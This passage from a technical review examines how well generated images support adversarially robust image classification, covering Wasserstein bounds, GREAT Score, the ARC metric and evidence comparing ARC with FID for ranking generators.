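A small change in average robustness can accompany a large change in robust accuracy. Suppose every generated image is 0.51 from the nearest error and every real image is 0.49 away. The two distributions may be only 0.02 apart, but under perturbations of up to 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% on the generated images and zero on the real ones.

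The pairing argument does give a guarantee for accuracy if the budget on real images is slightly smaller. Suppose a classifier withstands every perturbation of size up to ε on a generated image, and the paired real image is at most t away. The classifier then withstands every perturbation of size up to ε − t on the real image. At most a share cwd/t of the pairs can be more than t apart, so

$$\text{robust accuracy on real images at } \varepsilon-t\;\ge\;\text{robust accuracy on generated images at } \varepsilon\;-\;\frac{\mathrm{cwd}}{t}$$

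If the distance is 0.02 and t = 0.1, accuracy on real images at a budget of 0.4 is at most 20 points lower than accuracy on generated images at a budget of 0.5.

The requirement of equal class frequencies is easier to meet. The trainer can choose how many images of each class to draw from a class-conditional generator, or pseudo-label images from an unconditional generator and discard the surplus. Wrong pseudo-labels are a separate problem because they put images into the wrong class, which can increase the distance.

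A large distance doesn't prove that a generator is useless, because the bound has to hold even for the worst possible classifier. Suppose two real classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in a plane, and their generated versions lie at (−1, 5) and (1, 5). The distance is 5, but a vertical boundary halfway between the generated classes works just as well for the real ones. A generator that gave every photograph the same slight tint could also be far from the real distribution in ℓ2, yet a classifier trained on its images could still learn the right shapes.

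A large distribution-shift penalty can be harmless. If the real classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line and the generated ones at −10 and 10, a boundary at 0 has an average robustness of 10 on generated images and 1 on real ones. The penalty is 9, but 0 is also the midpoint between the real classes, so training on real images would give no better boundary. The penalty doesn't reflect this because the theorem compares one classifier on two distributions, rather than a classifier trained on generated images with one trained on real images.

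The theorem also doesn't limit the generalization penalty, so distance alone can't determine whether generated images will beat a small set of real ones. Distance is better suited to comparing generators that supply equal numbers of images, as in Sehwag and colleagues' ranking, which used a million images from each. If the generators' training robustness and generalization penalties are similar, most of the difference in results should come from distribution shift, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are similar.

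### Generated images as a test set

Because the theorem holds for any classifier, it also applies when generated images are used for testing instead of training. Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *GREAT Score*, estimate a classifier's robustness in this way, without running any attack. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose a class at random and generate an image of that class.
2. Run the classifier once and record its confidence in each class on a scale from 0 to 1.
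3. Subtract the highest confidence in any wrong class from the confidence in the correct class, and replace a negative result with zero.
4. Multiply by √(π/2), about 1.25, and average over all the generated images.

If the classifier gives the correct class a confidence of 0.9 and the next most likely class 0.3, the image scores 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.75. The confidences don't have to add up to 1.

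Li and colleagues present the score as a certified lower bound on average ℓ2 robustness over the generator's images. The proof appears to have a gap. It takes a limit on how much the average confidence gap can change when the generator's random input shifts, but applies it to changes in the generated image. Fawzi and colleagues treat robustness to these two kinds of change as separate quantities.

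The difference matters because a classifier can be highly confident about an image even when a very small change would make it misclassify that image. Multiplying the classifier's raw outputs by a large constant before converting them to confidences changes none of its answers, so its average robustness stays the same, but the confidence gap on every correctly classified image rises towards 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy would then score about 1.19, even if tiny perturbations could fool it.

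The score may still be useful for ranking classifiers. Li and colleagues tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, using 500 images from StyleGAN2, and on five ImageNet classifiers, using images from BigGAN. They compared the resulting rankings with RobustBench's, which use real test images. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Method, applied to generated images | Rank correlation with RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation with RobustBench, ImageNet |
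|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| GREAT Score, calibrated | 0.90 | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The uncalibrated score ranked the CIFAR-10 classifiers slightly less accurately than AutoAttack on the same generated images, but it was much faster, taking about 0.04 seconds per image for the largest networks, compared with about 60 seconds for AutoAttack. Five ImageNet classifiers are too few to show which method ranks better.

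The calibrated result is less impressive than it looks. Calibration adjusts how the classifier's raw outputs are converted into confidences to make the ranking agree better with the results of an attack, so the calibrated score is no longer independent of attacks. Li and colleagues also tried four ways of converting the outputs on the same 17 classifiers and adopted the one that correlated best with RobustBench. The correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.90.

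Their guarantee on sample size is also weak in practice. It requires 32e · ln(2/q)/τ² images to bring the average within τ of its true value with probability 1 − q. For 500 images and 95% probability, τ is 0.8, which is larger than any of the 17 scores (0.112 to 0.583). But the formula is very conservative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a τ of about 0.08, and Li and colleagues found the score quite stable at 500 images.

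The method needs only a classifier's outputs, so Li and colleagues could also apply it to six online services that classify faces by gender. All six scored lower on generated faces with eyeglasses than on those without. They confirmed the difference for one service, DeepFace, whose accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with eyeglasses and 89.0% for faces without.

### The gap between generated and real test images

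Li and colleagues assume that the generator approximates the real distribution well. The conditional Wasserstein distance measures how well it does, and a classifier's average robustness on generated images can differ from its average robustness on real ones by at most this distance. Because this error can affect both classifiers in a comparison, the one that is more robust on generated images is guaranteed to be more robust on real ones only if its lead is more than twice the distance.

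On CIFAR-10, all 17 classifiers had higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the generated images than RobustBench reports for real ones, by 5 to 14 points. The rankings also differed. The four most robust classifiers on generated images had all been trained with DDPM images, while the two most robust on real images, which had been trained with extra real photographs, ranked sixth and eleventh on generated ones. Testing on generated images may therefore favour classifiers trained on generated images, even when the training and test images come from different generators.

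GREAT Score itself changed less between generated and real images. In the preprint of *GREAT Score* (2023), scores on 500 real test images were between 0 and 0.094 lower than on generated ones. Two classifiers each have the same score on both sets to three decimal places, which is unlikely for different images and may be a copying error. The quality of the generator also seems to matter. Across five GANs and a DDPM, Li and colleagues found that generators with a higher Inception Score gave classifier rankings closer to RobustBench's.

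The same experiments indicate how small the conditional Wasserstein distance must be for the bound to be useful. Li and colleagues ran the CW attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools a classifier. The average change it found on generated images ranged from 1.08 to 1.94 across the 17 classifiers. As with any attack, these figures are upper bounds on true robustness. So if the distance between the real and generated images exceeds about 2, the theorem guarantees nothing about these classifiers' robustness on real images.

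The distance between the real and generated distributions is hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues report that DDPM images are on average 9.34 from the nearest real image, apparently in ℓ2 with colour values from 0 to 1. However these samples are paired with real images, the average distance within pairs must be at least 9.34. But a perfect generator's images would probably also be far from the nearest real image, because new photographs rarely match old ones pixel by pixel. We therefore can't tell from these pairings whether the underlying distributions are less than 2 apart. Sehwag and colleagues instead used ARC, a related quantity they could estimate by training classifiers to tell real images from generated ones.

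## How does ARC measure whether generated and real images can be told apart under attack?

ARC scores a generator by how well a *discriminator*, a classifier like the second network in a GAN, can tell its images from real ones while an adversary perturbs both. The score is the area under a curve that shows how the discriminator's accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, though Sehwag and colleagues never say what ARC stands for. They added the adversary because discriminators trained without one were almost perfect on nearly every generator.

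### Why an ordinary discriminator is no use

Sehwag and colleagues trained three networks to tell CIFAR-10 images from the output of seven generators: the DDPM, StyleGAN and five other GANs. Two of the networks were small, with two and four convolutional layers, and the third was a ResNet-18.

| Generator | Accuracy, two layers | Accuracy, four layers | Accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 59.1% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
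| StyleGAN | 94.3% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| WGAN-ALP | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| E2GAN | 97.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 92.2% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| NDA | 95.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| DiffBigGAN | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The four-layer network was right 94.6% to 99.9% of the time. With the ResNet-18, five of the seven generators tied at 99.9%, so its accuracy can't rank them.

Accuracy varies more between generators when the network is weaker. Sehwag and colleagues write that even their shallow networks exceed 90% accuracy, but the two-layer network reached only 59.1% on DDPM images. That low score would correctly identify the DDPM as the best generator, but it depends heavily on the choice of network, since adding two layers raises it to 97.0%. The two-layer network was also most accurate on images from WGAN-ALP, which was the third best of the seven generators for robust training.

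A discriminator's accuracy without an adversary is uninformative because it doesn't depend on how large a generator's errors are. Suppose real images contained only even colour values on the 0–255 scale. One generator reproduces them perfectly except that it adds 1 to every value, and another draws horses with five legs. A discriminator could identify both generators' images without a mistake. Yet the first generator's images would be almost as good for training as real ones, and an adversary could hide their flaw by changing each colour value by 1, whereas hiding a fifth leg takes a much larger change.

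### Robust discrimination accuracy

Sehwag and colleagues measure how large a perturbation the adversary needs. Let the discriminator σ answer 1 for "real" and 0 for "generated". Its *robust discrimination accuracy* at budget ε is the share of images it classifies correctly whatever the adversary does within that budget, with real and generated images counting equally:

$$A_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\sigma(x')=1 \text{ whenever } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{g\sim\tilde D}\big[\sigma(g')=0 \text{ whenever } d(g,g')\le\varepsilon\big]$$

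As before, D is the distribution of real images and D̃ that of generated ones. ARC uses the best possible discriminator at each budget and adds up its advantage over guessing:

$$A^*_\varepsilon=\max_\sigma A_\varepsilon(\sigma),\qquad \mathrm{ARC}(D,\tilde D)=\int_0^\infty\Big(A^*_\varepsilon-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

The first formula in the paper has "min" instead of "max". This must be a misprint, because the minimum would select the worst discriminator, which gets every image wrong at every budget.

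A discriminator that always answers "real" classifies half the images correctly at any perturbation budget, so the best accuracy never falls below ½. Subtracting ½ from this accuracy keeps the area finite. A low ARC means small perturbations are enough to make real and generated images indistinguishable.

In the simplest case, every real image is the same point and every generated image is another point at distance t. A discriminator with its boundary halfway between them is always right while the adversary's budget is below t/2. At t/2, the adversary can move both images to the midpoint, and accuracy drops to 50%. The area between the accuracy curve and 50% is ½ · t/2 = t/4, so the distance between the two points is 4 times ARC.

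### Pairs that can meet in the middle

For other distributions, the best accuracy any classifier could reach under attack depends on how closely real images can be paired with generated ones. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) give the formula for two equally common classes, which here are "real" and "generated".

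Any pairing J of real images x with generated images g gives an upper bound on the discriminator's accuracy under attack. If two paired images are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, changing each by at most ε. The discriminator gives only one answer there, so it gets at least one of the two images wrong. If the images are more than 2ε apart, it may get both right. Its accuracy is therefore at most ½ on close pairs and 1 on distant ones, which makes it at most ½ + ½ · Pr[d(x, g) > 2ε] overall.

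This limit holds for every pairing, including the one that leaves the fewest partners more than 2ε apart. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the best discriminator reaches the limit set by that pairing:

$$A^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\min_J\,\Pr_{(x,g)\sim J}\big[d(x,g)>2\varepsilon\big]$$

At ε = 0, the minimum is the *total variation distance*, which is 1 for any two distributions that don't overlap, however close they are. This is why the two imaginary generators score equally badly with an ordinary discriminator.

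For finite sets of images, the formula follows from a theorem about graphs. Given n real and n generated images, a line connects each real image to every generated image at most 2ε away. The discriminator must get at least one end of every line wrong. If the images it gets wrong touch every line, it can get all the others right, because no real image among them is within 2ε of a generated one. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest set of images touching every line has m images, where m is the largest number of connected pairs that can be formed without using an image twice. The best discriminator therefore makes m errors on 2n images, and its accuracy is 1 − m/(2n). Pydi and Jog prove the general case with Strassen's theorem, which plays the same role for continuous distributions.

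Pydi and Jog show that the best possible accuracy under attack is 50% if and only if real and generated images can be paired so that no two partners are more than 2ε apart. The curve therefore reaches chance when ε is half the largest distance between partners, under the pairing that makes this distance as small as possible.

### From the area to the conditional Wasserstein distance

The pairing formula leads to Sehwag and colleagues' second theorem, which states that 4 · ARC is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance when the classes are equally common in both distributions. Substitute the formula into the definition of ARC and write t for 2ε:

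$$4\cdot\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\min_J\Pr_J\big[d(x,g)>t\big]\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^\infty\Pr_{J^*}\big[d(x,g)>t\big]\,dt=\mathbb{E}_{J^*}\big[d(x,g)\big]=\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

Here J* matches each real image with a generated image of the same class so that the average distance between paired images is as small as possible. The inequality holds because, at each t, J* can do no better than the best pairing for that t. The next step uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral over t of the probability that the quantity exceeds t.

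4 · ARC can be smaller than the distance for two reasons. First, the pairing of real and generated images can change with the budget in ARC, but must stay fixed in the distance. For example, two real images might lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two generated ones at 1 and 2. At budgets below ½, the adversary can only confuse the two images at 1, so the best discriminator gets three of the four images right. At budgets of ½ or more, the adversary can move the real image at 0 and the generated one at 1 to 0.5, and the real image at 1 and the generated one at 2 to 1.5, which reduces accuracy to 50%. ARC is therefore ¼ · ½ = 1/8, and 4 · ARC is ½. The distance is 1, because no pairing has an average distance below 1.

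Second, ARC's pairings can cross class boundaries, so a real cat can have a generated dog as its partner.

Sehwag and colleagues also state that the two sides are equal when the real and generated images of each class lie uniformly on two spheres with the same centre. Suppose the radii are 1 and 3. The pairing with the smallest average distance matches points in the same direction, which are all 2 apart. A discriminator with its boundary at radius 2 classifies every image correctly until the attack budget reaches 1, where its accuracy drops to 50%. ARC is therefore ½, so 4 · ARC is 2, the same as the average distance.

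The proof covers only a single pair of spheres, and the claim can fail with more than one class. For example, suppose the real cats and generated dogs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the generated cats and real dogs lie on a sphere of radius 2 with the same centre. Without labels, the real and generated images have identical distributions, so ARC is 0, but the conditional Wasserstein distance is 1.

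### A worked example with two Gaussians

Suppose the real images follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the generated images follow the same distribution with its centre shifted by an ℓ2 distance of 2. Shifting every real image by the same amount gives the generated distribution, and no pairing of real and generated images has a lower average distance. With a single class, the conditional Wasserstein distance is therefore exactly 2.

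The best discriminator's boundary lies halfway between the centres, 1 away from each. An adversary with budget ε effectively moves both clouds ε closer to the boundary. By Pydi and Jog's result for Gaussians, the best accuracy is Φ(1 − ε) for ε < 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust discrimination accuracy | 84.1% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 59.9% | 50% |

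The area above 50% is

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^1\Big(\Phi(u)-\tfrac12\Big)\,du=\Phi(1)+\varphi(1)-\varphi(0)-\tfrac12\approx 0.184$$

where φ is the normal density. So 4 · ARC is about 0.74, little more than a third of the true distance. The clouds overlap, and at small budgets the adversary benefits from pairing images that are already close together while giving up on the rest.

The size of this shortfall depends on how far apart the clouds are:

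| True distance | 4 · ARC | Distance divided by 4 · ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

When the clouds are close together, ARC is roughly proportional to the square of the distance. A generator with a quarter of another's ARC might therefore be only half as far from the real images. The order of the generators stays the same in this example, but ratios of ARC values exaggerate the differences between good generators.

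### How the norm affects the score

Against an ℓ2 adversary, only the distance between the two Gaussian centres matters, but against an ℓ∞ adversary, how a generator spreads its errors over the image matters too. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the ℓ∞ case. The adversary can move each Gaussian by up to ε in each coordinate, so it can remove a difference of up to 2ε between the centres in that coordinate.

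For example, two generators might both have centres at an ℓ2 distance of 2 from the real centre, with the first shifted by 0.2 in each of 100 coordinates and the second by 2 in one coordinate. An ordinary discriminator reaches 84.1% accuracy on both. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can cancel the first generator's shift completely, so accuracy falls to 50%, but for the second it falls only to 81.6%. Their ARCs are 0.018 and 0.184, respectively.

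In ℓ∞, ARC therefore gives little weight to small errors spread over many pixels and more to large errors in a few. This suits a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, which has to ignore small changes to every pixel. But it means ARC can rank generators differently in different norms, so the norm should match the attack the classifier will face.

### A low score does not guarantee robustness

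Sehwag and colleagues present ARC as a stand-in for the conditional Wasserstein distance, which limits how much average robustness can change between generated and real images. They prove that this distance is at least 4 · ARC, but guaranteeing robustness from a low ARC would require the distance to be at most some multiple of ARC.

The distance can exceed 4 · ARC by any factor. Suppose we extend the earlier example so that the real images lie at 0, 1, 2, …, 99 and the generated ones at 1, 2, 3, …, 100. At budgets below ½, the best discriminator recognizes the real image at 0 and the generated one at 100 but does no better than chance on the rest, so its accuracy is 50.5%. The distance is still 1, but 4 · ARC is 0.01.

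For images, there is a weak limit in the useful direction if we ignore labels, since no two images can be more than some distance B apart. The smallest share of partners that a pairing must leave more than t apart never rises with t, so it is at most 4 · ARC/t. A pairing that achieves this share has an average distance of at most t for the close partners plus B times the share of distant ones. Choosing the best t gives

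$$\text{Wasserstein distance without labels}\;\le\;4\sqrt{B\cdot\mathrm{ARC}}$$

With colour values from 0 to 1, B is 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. This limit would fall to the usual budget of 8/255 only if ARC were about 0.016/255, which is a very demanding standard.

Even this weak guarantee fails when images have labels, because the robust discriminator receives images without their classes. A generator that produced perfect images with shuffled labels would have an ARC of 0, the best possible score. The conditional Wasserstein distance does reflect the shuffling, and is 5 in the earlier example with cats at 0 and dogs at 10.

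For the same reason, wrong pseudo-labels can make a classifier worse without changing ARC.

Computing ARC separately for each class and averaging the results would fix the problem. This could use one discriminator per class, or a single discriminator that also receives the label. In the example with shuffled cats and dogs, half of the images labelled "cat" are 10 away from the real cats, so the adversary can't hide them with a budget below 5. Each class has an ARC of 1.25, and 4 · ARC equals the true distance of 5. The average over classes is never lower than the ordinary ARC, because a discriminator given the label can do at least as well as one without it, and four times this average is at most the conditional Wasserstein distance. Sehwag and colleagues used the version without labels.

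A high ARC implies that the conditional Wasserstein distance is large. But a generator can be far from the real distribution and still be useful, for example if it gives every photograph the same slight tint. The theorems therefore explain why ARC might track a generator's usefulness, but they don't prove that it ranks generators correctly.

### Estimating ARC from samples

The pairing formula could be used to compute ARC without training a network. Bhagoji and colleagues used it to find the lowest possible error between two image classes, such as CIFAR-10's cats and horses. They took 2,000 training images from each class and computed the distance between every cross-class pair. For each budget ε, they marked the pairs more than 2ε apart and used a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the fewest marked pairs.

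Matching gives an exact answer for the sampled images, but it would estimate ARC poorly. ARC concerns the distributions behind the images, whereas the best discriminator for a fixed set can memorize which images are real and which are generated. In ℓ∞, Bhagoji and colleagues found their image classes so well separated that the lowest possible error was almost always zero below a budget of 0.5, half the full colour range. Two separate batches of real photographs would probably look well separated too, so matching would give even a perfect generator a bad score.

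Sehwag and colleagues avoid rewarding memorization by training a network on some images and testing it on others. For each generator, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw a million generated images and set 10,000 of them aside. Together with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, these form a balanced validation set.
2. Choose a budget ε and adversarially train a ResNet-18 to tell the remaining generated images from the 50,000 real training images. Training lasts 100 epochs of 391 steps each. With batches of 128, one epoch covers the real training set once, and all 100 epochs cover the generated images about five times.
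3. Attack the validation images with the same budget and measure the network's accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a new network for each budget.
5. Subtract ½ from each accuracy and compute the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines.

They combine the results of three runs to reduce the effect of chance.

The trapezoid rule works well if the budgets are close enough together. For the five budgets in the Gaussian table, it gives 0.1836, and the exact value is 0.1844. But Sehwag and colleagues do not state in the paper's text how many budgets they used or in what unit. Their reported ARCs run from 0.06 for the DDPM to 1.55 for the worst GAN. These can't be ℓ∞ values on a scale from 0 to 1, because a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, which limits ARC to 0.25. A unit of 1/255 seems likely, since they used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25/255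 to score individual images.

On that assumption, the DDPM's ARC of 0.06 matches a straight-line fall in accuracy from 98.3% at no perturbation to 50% at 0.25/255. The spacing between perturbation budgets greatly affects ARC when the curve is this steep. If the smallest non-zero budget had been 1/255, the trapezoid rule would have given the same generator an ARC of 0.24.

### Two sources of error

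A trained network is rarely the best possible discriminator, so it tends to make ARC too low. Experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that this underestimate can be large. They adversarially trained networks to separate pairs of image classes and compared the networks' error with the lowest possible error on the same images. The gap grew with the attack budget. Beyond an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, training failed to converge. A discriminator accuracy of 50% may therefore mean that training failed, even though a better discriminator exists. Part of the gap may have a different cause, because the lowest possible error is calculated for classifiers that are allowed to memorize the images.

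The DDPM's score is probably too low for this reason. By the earlier limit of 4 · ARC/t, a true ARC of 0.06/255 would mean that at most 24% of real images lack a generated partner within 1/255. At least 76% would then have a partner that differs by no more than one level in any colour value. That seems implausibly accurate for a generator, and the ResNet-18 more likely missed differences that survive small perturbations.

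Weak attacks cause the opposite error, raising ARC by making the discriminator look more accurate than it is. If the attack is strong, the measured value of 4 · ARC is still a lower bound on the conditional Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error, because no trained network can be more accurate than the best discriminator.

Another problem arises when a trained network does worse than chance. In the Gaussian example, the halfway boundary is best for budgets below 1, but at a budget of 1.5 its accuracy is only 31%. Pydi and Jog point out that always giving the same answer is better at such budgets. Sehwag and colleagues' formula for the area would count accuracies below 50% as negative, which would lower the score. Replacing them with 50% would prevent this.

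Measured ARC therefore depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the generator. It can still rank generators correctly if the errors are similar for all of them, but values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same network, attack and budgets.

### What ARC costs

ARC requires much more computation than FID, which only passes images through a pretrained network. Sehwag and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell whether ARC requires less computation than training a robust classifier directly.

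Each discriminator trains on about five million real and five million generated images, counting repeats. Sehwag and colleagues usually train classifiers for 200 epochs, but they don't state how many steps an epoch has when they train on a million generated images. An epoch could match the size of the real training set, as it does for the discriminators, or cover the full million. The comparison below assumes the same number of attack steps per image and, for illustration, five budgets.

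| Procedure | Images processed in training, counting repeats |
|---|---|
| One discriminator | 10 million |
| ARC with five budgets and one run | 50 million |
| ARC with five budgets and three runs | 150 million |
| Robust classifier, 50,000 images per epoch | 10 million |
| Robust classifier, one million images per epoch | 200 million |

Three runs of ARC would take fifteen times as much compute as one run of the direct classifier test with short epochs, or three quarters as much as one run with long epochs. If the direct test were also run three times, ARC would take five times or a quarter as much compute, respectively.

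ARC doesn't reduce the amount of sampling either, since Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images from each generator for both procedures. The direct test also produces a usable classifier, and its result reflects the quality of the labels.

ARC has the practical advantage of needing no pseudo-labels, so a researcher can score an unconditional generator without first choosing a labeller. A robust discriminator can also score individual images, while a single accuracy figure describes only the whole generator. Sehwag and colleagues define an image's *synthetic score* as the discriminator's lowest output for any perturbed version of the image within the budget, and they prefer images with low scores. This preference makes sense if the output is the probability that the image is generated, although their definition of robust accuracy uses 1 for real images. An image then has a low score if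 a small perturbation can make the discriminator classify it as real. They used this score to filter the DDPM images for their main CIFAR-10 result.

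## How strong is the evidence that ARC ranks generators better than FID?

The main evidence for ARC is a single CIFAR-10 experiment in which ARC ranked all seven generators correctly and FID misplaced six. Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images from each generator, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on those images alone, and measured its robust accuracy on the real test images. They treated the ranking by this transferred robust accuracy as the correct one. They also trained a ResNet-18 normally on each set of images and measured its clean accuracy.

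| Generator | Source of labels | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | FID | Inception Score | Nearest-neighbour distance | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Separate classifier | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 9.46 | 9.34 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 10.24 | 9.42 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | Separate classifier | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 8.34 | 10.10 | 1.09 |
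| E2GAN | Separate classifier | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 8.51 | 8.96 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 9.17 | 9.84 | 1.30 |
| NDA | Generator | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 8.47 | 9.72 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 9.16 | 9.73 | 1.55 |

A higher Inception Score is better, and for the other three scores lower is better.

### How far off each score was

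FID wrongly ranks StyleGAN just ahead of the DDPM, but its largest errors are on other generators. WGAN-ALP has the worst FID of the seven but ranked third by how much its samples improved robustness, and DiffBigGAN is fourth by FID but ranked last. On average, FID misplaces a generator by 1.7 places, compared with 2.3 for a random order.

The rank correlation between FID and robust accuracy follows from the same errors. If d is the number of places by which a score misplaces a generator and n is the number of generators, it is

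$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 32}{7\times 48}\approx 0.43$$

The next table gives the same figures for the other scores, calculated from Sehwag and colleagues' results. A positive correlation means better scores go with higher accuracy.

| Score | Average error, in places | Rank correlation with robust accuracy | Rank correlation with clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
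| FID | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Inception Score | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Two-layer discriminator, no adversary | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| FID in CIFAR-10 features | 2.6 | −0.14 | −0.46 |

FID and Inception Score put the seven generators in the same order, so they count as one piece of evidence rather than two.

FID might have failed because it uses features from a network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs differ from those in CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues tested this by recomputing FID with features from LaNet, a network trained on CIFAR-10. The ranking got worse, ending up further from the true order than a random ranking would be on average. DiffBigGAN, the least useful generator, moved up to second place with a score of 0.64, and the DDPM fell to fourth with 0.90.

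Without perturbations, the two-layer discriminator ranks the seven generators no better than FID does. This indicates how much the adversary contributes to ARC, though the comparison isn't exact because ARC uses a ResNet-18, which is too accurate without an adversary to give a full ranking.

### Could the perfect ranking be luck?

Seven generators can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a score unrelated to robustness would have a one in 5,040 chance of ranking them all correctly. By contrast, about one random order in six would reach a rank correlation of 0.43 or more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ARC measures something relevant, but it leaves open whether FID does.

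The order of the last three generators is uncertain because they lie within 1.3 points of each other, and only 0.3 points separate DiffCrBigGAN from NDA. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2022) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.28 points in robust accuracy when each CIFAR-10 classifier was trained three times. With that much noise, a second run could easily swap DiffCrBigGAN and NDA.

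The seven generators form 21 pairs, and ARC still leads FID if we leave out the three pairs among the last three generators. It orders all 18 remaining pairs correctly, while FID orders 11 correctly. ARC also leads without the DDPM, the only diffusion model in the experiment. Among the six GANs, ARC's ranking is still perfect, while FID's rank correlation with robust accuracy falls to 0.14.

ARC is much less reliable for measuring how much generators differ than for ranking them. The biggest gap between neighbouring ARC values, 0.77, is between StyleGAN and WGAN-ALP, whose robust accuracies differ by only 1.5 points. E2GAN and DiffCrBigGAN differ by just 0.11 in ARC but by 5.9 points in robust accuracy. If one generator's ARC is 0.1 lower than another's, the gain in robust accuracy could be half a point or six points.

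The experiment also covers only one dataset. Sehwag and colleagues had two generators each for CelebA and ImageNet but report no ARC values for them. They introduced ARC and tested it on the same seven generators, without a second set to confirm the result. They compared ARC only with transferred robust accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 results report the gain from adding generated images to real ones for only two generators, the DDPM and StyleGAN. ARC orders that pair correctly, but there was a 50% chance of that happening by luck.

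### Two sources of labels

Differences in how the images were labeled may explain FID's errors in the table of results, a possibility Sehwag and colleagues don't discuss. The DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN are unconditional, so LaNet, which scores 99.0% on real CIFAR-10 test images, supplied pseudo-labels for their output. The other four generators are class-conditional. When asked for a cat, a class-conditional generator can produce an image closer to a dog, which then goes into the training set labeled as a cat. The comparison therefore tests the labels as well as the images.

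FID ignores labels, so it can't reflect any difference between the two labelling methods. If that difference matters, FID should do worse when it compares generators labelled by different methods. Twelve of the 21 pairs are of this kind, and in the other nine both generators use the same method.

| Score and target | Correct pairs, same source of labels (of 9) | Correct pairs, different sources (of 12) |
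|---|---|---|
| FID, robust accuracy | 7 | 6 |
| ARC, robust accuracy | 9 | 12 |
| FID, clean accuracy | 9 | 4 |
| ARC, clean accuracy | 7 | 10 |

Within each group, FID's ranking differs from the ranking by robust accuracy only in the order of two neighbours. FID ranks E2GAN ahead of WGAN-ALP in one group and DiffBigGAN ahead of NDA in the other. Across the groups, it orders 6 of 12 pairs correctly, no better than chance. In all six pairs it gets wrong, the generator with LaNet's labels had the worse FID but gave higher robust accuracy.

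Two pairs of generators have nearly the same FID but different sources of labels. The DDPM and StyleGAN differ by 0.25 in FID, and the DDPM leads by 8.1 points of robust accuracy. WGAN-ALP and NDA differ by 0.35, and WGAN-ALP leads by 10.1 points. In both pairs, the generator with LaNet's labels has higher robust accuracy despite a slightly worse FID.

The split is even sharper in clean accuracy, where all three generators with LaNet's labels beat all four conditional ones. This would happen by chance one time in 35. Within each group, FID orders clean accuracy perfectly. Putting the generators with LaNet's labels first, and then sorting each group by FID, therefore gives the correct order of clean accuracy for all seven. The same ranking has a rank correlation of 0.82 with robust accuracy. This rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it can't be relied on elsewhere. But it shows that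 FID could have performed poorly in this experiment largely because the experiment mixed two kinds of labels.

ARC's results are the best reply to this objection. The discriminator receives images without labels, just as FID does, yet ARC orders all twelve mixed pairs correctly for robust accuracy. If the images in the two groups were equally good and only the labels differed, a score that doesn't use labels should make mistakes across the groups too. There are 35 ways to combine the two groups' orders, so if ARC had ordered each group correctly but combined them by luck, it would have had one chance in 35 of getting the right result. Some of the difference between the groups is therefore probably in the images themselves.

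We can roughly estimate how much LaNet's labels affect the comparison by assuming they added the same number of points to the robust accuracy of all three unconditional generators, then subtracting those points. Subtracting fewer than 5.9 points doesn't change the order of the seven generators, so ARC's ranking remains perfect. Subtracting nine points, about the average lead in the two pairs with similar FIDs, lowers ARC's rank correlation to 0.75 and raises FID's to 0.54. ARC still does better, but with only seven generators this difference is weak evidence.

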